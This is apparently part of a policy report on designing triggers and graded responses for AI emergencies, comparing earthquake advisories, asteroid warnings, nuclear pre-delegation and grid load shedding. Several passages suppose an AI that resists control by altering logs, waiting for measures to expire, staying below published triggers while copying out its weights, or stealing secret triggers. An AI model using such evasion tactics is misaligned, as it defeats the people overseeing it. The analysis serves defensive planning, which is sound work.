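Japan first issued the advisory on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki. It covered 707 municipalities, according to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency. Newsday reported confusion, stockpiling, closed beaches and slower trains during a holiday week. No megaquake came, and the government lifted the advisory after seven days.

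Manabu Hashimoto, a former director of a disaster research institute in Kyoto, told The Japan Times (2024) that a weekly chance of around 0.5 percent did not justify the disruption, and that people should always be prepared. The seismologist Naoshi Hirata, who chairs the committee that assesses the signals, replied that the aim was only to nudge people into checking. In a survey of 9,400 people, about 20 percent had checked their food and water and 2 percent had changed their travel plans. Hirata seems right about the official advice, which asked little enough of people to be justified by a 1-in-200 risk. But the government had not told anyone to cancel trips or avoid the coast. Much of the disruption came from towns and businesses deciding for themselves what the advisory meant, and Hirata acknowledged that many people had never heard of the system.

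Toda, Stein and Sevilgen describe the trigger as any earthquake of magnitude 7.0 or greater inside the zone. In January 2025 a slightly smaller earthquake struck the same area, and the agency investigated but issued no advisory. The danger was probably only slightly lower than after a magnitude 7.0 earthquake, but a fixed threshold means officials don't have to argue over every earthquake.

The trigger also works when people disagree about the base rate. The Japanese government used to put the chance of a Nankai megaquake within 30 years at 70 to 80 percent. The South China Morning Post's *Tsunami from Japan megaquake could destroy 2 million cars* (2026) gives the current official figure as 60 to 90 percent or higher, and one critic thinks it could be below 30 percent. People can tell whether an earthquake reached magnitude 7 without settling this disagreement. Estimates of how often AI systems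 will attack are even less reliable, which is a good reason to tie triggers to events that people can confirm.

### A 1 percent chance of an asteroid

Observatories and space agencies have agreed on probability thresholds for responding to asteroids. The International Asteroid Warning Network issues a warning when an object more than 10 metres wide has over a 1 percent chance of hitting Earth. If such an object is over 50 metres wide and might hit within 50 years, space agencies also start planning possible missions. Planning on the ground, such as for evacuation, should begin when the chance of impact reaches 10 percent for an object over 20 metres wide that might hit within 20 years.

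Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024 and estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. Its chance of hitting Earth in December 2032 passed 1 percent in late January 2025, and the network issued a warning. The space agencies' advisory group met and decided to wait for more observations. NASA's estimate of the impact risk rose to 3.1 percent on 18 February and fell to 0.004 percent by 24 February.

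The probability rises and then collapses because of the geometry, not because astronomers made a mistake. They start with a long band of places where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and new observations shorten it. While Earth is still inside the band, it takes up a growing share and the probability goes up. Once the band no longer includes Earth, the probability drops almost to zero. If the estimates are sound, 99 of every 100 asteroids that reach 1 percent will miss. This rate of false alarms is acceptable because the response to a 1 percent chance is mostly to point more telescopes at the asteroid.

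The rule works because several teams can calculate the probability from the same public observations and get nearly the same answer. No such calculation exists for an AI attack, so a probability trigger would let officials pick the number that suited them.

### Pre-delegation and Perimeter

In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised several senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack had begun and they could not reach him in time. This is pre-delegation, which means giving a subordinate authority in advance to act if stated conditions are met. It stops an enemy from winning by killing one person or cutting a few cables, but it also increases the number of people who can start a war by mistake. In 1961, President Kennedy's adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him that a commander who lost contact with Washington might do this.

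The Soviet Union built a partly automatic version, called Perimeter, and put it into service in 1985. Russia has published little about it. According to Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on nuclear command systems, leaders first had to switch it on in a crisis. It then checked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for loss of contact with the leadership. It detected explosions using sensors for things such as light, shaking and radiation. If it found both conditions, officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would fly over the country transmitting the order to fire. Soviet leaders apparently considered and rejected a version without the officers.

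Yarynich thought Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader with a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if the warning was real and the leader died. Similarly, in an AI emergency, a head of government might wait longer for confirmation if data centres had standing orders to disconnect when an attack cut off the capital.

Gruetzemacher raises the more drastic possibility that the largest shutdowns might go ahead by default if nobody could reach the people who control the infrastructure. But lost contact is a poor trigger by itself, because a storm can cause it, and so can a government that has just shut down the networks. Perimeter also required physical evidence of an attack, and even then it left the last step to people.

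### When a machine can act alone

Load shedding suits automation for three reasons. First, each relay measures the current in its own wires, so an attacker would have to disturb the grid itself or tamper with many relays. Second, the relay disconnects only particular neighbourhoods, and engineers can normally reconnect them within hours. Third, a person would be too slow, since a grid can collapse in seconds, whereas with asteroids there are usually years to think. Perimeter had physical signals and little time, but its action was neither local nor reversible, which is a strong argument for having officers in the bunker.

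An AI emergency will rarely meet all these conditions, since the alarm will often come from logs that the AI could have altered. A separate meter is harder for the AI to manipulate, but it cannot distinguish an attack from normal heavy use. Automatic action is therefore easiest to defend when it slows one model or disconnects one site, and very hard to defend when it cuts power to a whole region.

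The right trigger also depends on the kind of emergency. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, such as AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, from attacks by a system that resists control. An automatic circuit breaker works well for accidents, which usually stop once the connection is broken. An attacking system adapts, and Gruetzemacher would have people authorise each escalation against it. But the two kinds of emergency may look identical in the first few minutes, when the breaker has to act.

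Gruetzemacher also wants breakers to fail safe, so that a damaged one disconnects the system instead of leaving it running. This seems right for a single data centre, but on a regional grid it would let anyone who could damage the breaker cause a blackout.

### An illustrative graded plan

The plan below is an illustration, and no government has adopted it. All its numbers are invented.

| Step | Trigger | Who decides | Action | Ends after |
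| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Throttle | One alert that staff cannot explain within 30 minutes | Software or the duty engineer | Slow the model and suspend its outside access | 6 hours |
| 2. Isolate | Evidence that an AI is acting outside its operator's control | The site's operator, or a duty official if the operator refuses | Disconnect the site from networks | 24 hours |
| 3. Compute shutdown | Independent confirmation, and a credible risk of mass harm | A minister | Stop the model, or most AI computing, nationwide | 3 days, unless a judge extends it |
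| 4. Grid cut | The same evidence, a check in person, and signs that the compute shutdown has failed | The head of government and a second senior official | Cut a region's power, sparing hospitals and waterworks | 12 hours, unless both renew it |

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a monitor flags a model for sending data to an unknown server. Nobody can explain it by 2:30, so the software throttles the model. At 4:00 an engineer finds that the model has been using stolen passwords, and the operator isolates the site. If the passwords turn out to belong to an authorised test, the operator reconnects the site, and the country has lost a few hours of one data centre's work. If instead a water company reports at 7:00, from its own records, that someone is using the same passwords to change its pump settings, the minister has independent confirmation and orders a compute shutdown.

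This timetable would be too slow for a fast attack. A system that doubled the number of machines it controlled every 20 minutes would go from one machine to more than 32,000 between 2:00 and 7:00. Officials must therefore be free to skip steps when the evidence already supports a higher one, and a deputy needs authority delegated in advance in case the minister is asleep or unreachable.

Grading the response to alerts makes false alarms much less expensive. Suppose 100 alerts a year lead to throttling at $50,000 each, five of them lead to isolation at $50 million each, and one every 20 years leads to a $20 billion compute shutdown. This plan would cost about $1.3 billion a year, compared with $2 trillion a year for ordering a compute shutdown after every alert.

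The grid cut comes last because it adds little once the earlier steps have been taken. At roughly the rates seen in the 2003 blackout, cutting power to 10 million people for a day might cost $2.5 billion, including deaths, which is much less than the compute shutdown would cost. But once the compute shutdown has stopped every machine whose owner cooperates, the grid cut might avert only another 0.25 percent of a $10 trillion loss, or $25 billion. Its threshold is therefore $2.5 billion divided by $25 billion, or 10 percent. A single alarm in the earlier detector example had a 2.6 percent chance of being real, so it would justify the compute shutdown but not the grid cut.

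Other proposals grade the evidence differently. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* has a scale on which level 2 covers isolated incidents, level 4 includes strategic concealment or measurable harm, and level 5 means control mechanisms have fundamentally failed. Its lower levels depend on patterns across many deployments, which take time to emerge, so they are better for deciding how alert to be than whether to disconnect a site immediately. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* proposes eight criteria for assessors to work through in order. Requiring many criteria can cause assessors to miss real emergencies. If a real emergency had to meet all eight, and assessors judged each one correctly 95 percent of the time, independently, they would escalate only 66 percent of real emergencies.

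### Ending the action

Japan has an unusually simple rule for ending an earthquake alert. *Study on the Basic Framework of the Operation of the Nankai Trough* (Ohtani and Tanihara, 2023) explains that the government lifts the evacuation after a week without another large earthquake, whatever the instruments show, because seismologists cannot tell when the danger has passed.

The Cabinet Office's figures support the choice of a week. A second great earthquake followed within the first week in 7 cases, and later within three years in 10 more. Spread over that period, the later risk averages about 0.07 percent a week, close to the normal level for the Nankai Trough. Staying away longer would have protected people from more earthquakes in total, but each extra week would have added little protection for a great deal of disruption and expense.

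However, an AI that knows when a measure will expire may wait until then to act. Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until people have verified that the threat is gone, which could mean indefinitely. One way to reconcile these views is to let measures that hurt the public expire while keeping suspect machines off. Gruetzemacher notes that containment might hold if power returned but networks stayed disconnected, and suggests restarting data centres in a restricted "safe mode" for checks. In the illustrative plan, the 24-hour limit would apply to the whole site, but inspectors could hold the suspect model's machines for longer.

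Hospitals and waterworks cannot wait for that verification. Texas utilities keep a list of circuits to spare from power cuts, including those that serve hospitals, police stations and important water facilities. But most of the gas wells and processing plants that FERC and NERC surveyed were not protected. Some lost power in the cuts, which reduced the fuel supply to power stations. Investigators could not tell how much this added to the gas shortage, because cold weather had already disrupted the supply. Texas relied on facilities such as gas pipelines to apply for protection. A government planning a grid cut should compile the list itself and include whatever it needs to restart the grid.

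Sparing too many circuits leaves too few to rotate the outages among. At the worst point, ERCOT had to cut about 28 percent of peak demand while reserving another 25 percent for the automatic relays. That left less than half for rotation, even before it spared the hospitals. A data centre on the same circuit as a hospital might also keep its power. Backup generators would help with both problems if somebody has tested them and their fuel lasts longer than the 12-hour limit.

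### Drills and reviews

Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly. They also call for rapid, flexible containment measures, and warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A company can check whether it is fast enough by sending an unannounced test alert and timing how long its staff take to isolate a site.

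Grid operators offer a model for rehearsing drastic action with little disruption. Southwest Power Pool, for example, sends utilities a test order every quarter, and they confirm how much power they would cut but don't cut it. ERCOT cancelled its winter drills in 2020 because of the pandemic. Its operators still coped on the night of the emergency, so the missed drills may not have mattered much, but rehearsing a three-day cut might have exposed the problem with rotating outages.

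Ministers need practice as well. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing an AI crisis. Such exercises rehearse the decision but don't test whether the data centre's night manager answers the phone, so a country also needs drills that do.

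Every activation should lead to a review, including those that end after six hours. Reviewers can compare the number of false alarms with the number the plan expected, and raise or lower the trigger if the two differ widely. Somebody must also have a duty to act on the findings. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) covers the fourth time in ten years that cold weather had endangered the grid, and official reports had followed the other three.

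### Published or secret triggers

If a government publishes its triggers, an adversary can stay just below them. An AI that knew two compromised sites would trigger a compute shutdown might compromise only one until it was ready. People respond to known limits too. In January 2016, China began halting its stock markets for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and for the rest of the day after a 7 percent fall. Traders apparently rushed to sell before the halts, and the regulator suspended the scheme within four days. A hoaxer could also set off a published trigger on purpose.

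Staying below a trigger makes an attack harder, though. Suppose a site disconnects when more than 1 percent of a model's weights leave in a day. A model that stayed under the limit would need more than 100 days to copy itself out. If other checks had a 2 percent chance of catching it each day, it would have only about a 13 percent chance of finishing unnoticed.

Secret triggers have worse problems. Operators cannot practise a rule they have never seen, and courts and legislators cannot tell whether officials followed it. Eisenhower's instructions stayed classified for decades, so the public could not question who had the power to start a nuclear war. The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret too, so the system could not deter an American first strike. A capable AI might also steal a secret trigger, and the secrecy would then keep it only from the public.

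A government could publish the actions it might take, the evidence each requires, who decides and the time limits, but keep the detectors' exact settings confidential and change them often. An inspector from outside the agency could check the settings against the published rules. Investigators could also examine a random sample of incidents that fell below the trigger, so that an attacker could not count on avoiding scrutiny by staying below it. The rules would still need to let officials act below the trigger, provided they recorded their reasons, because an unforeseen attack might never set it off.
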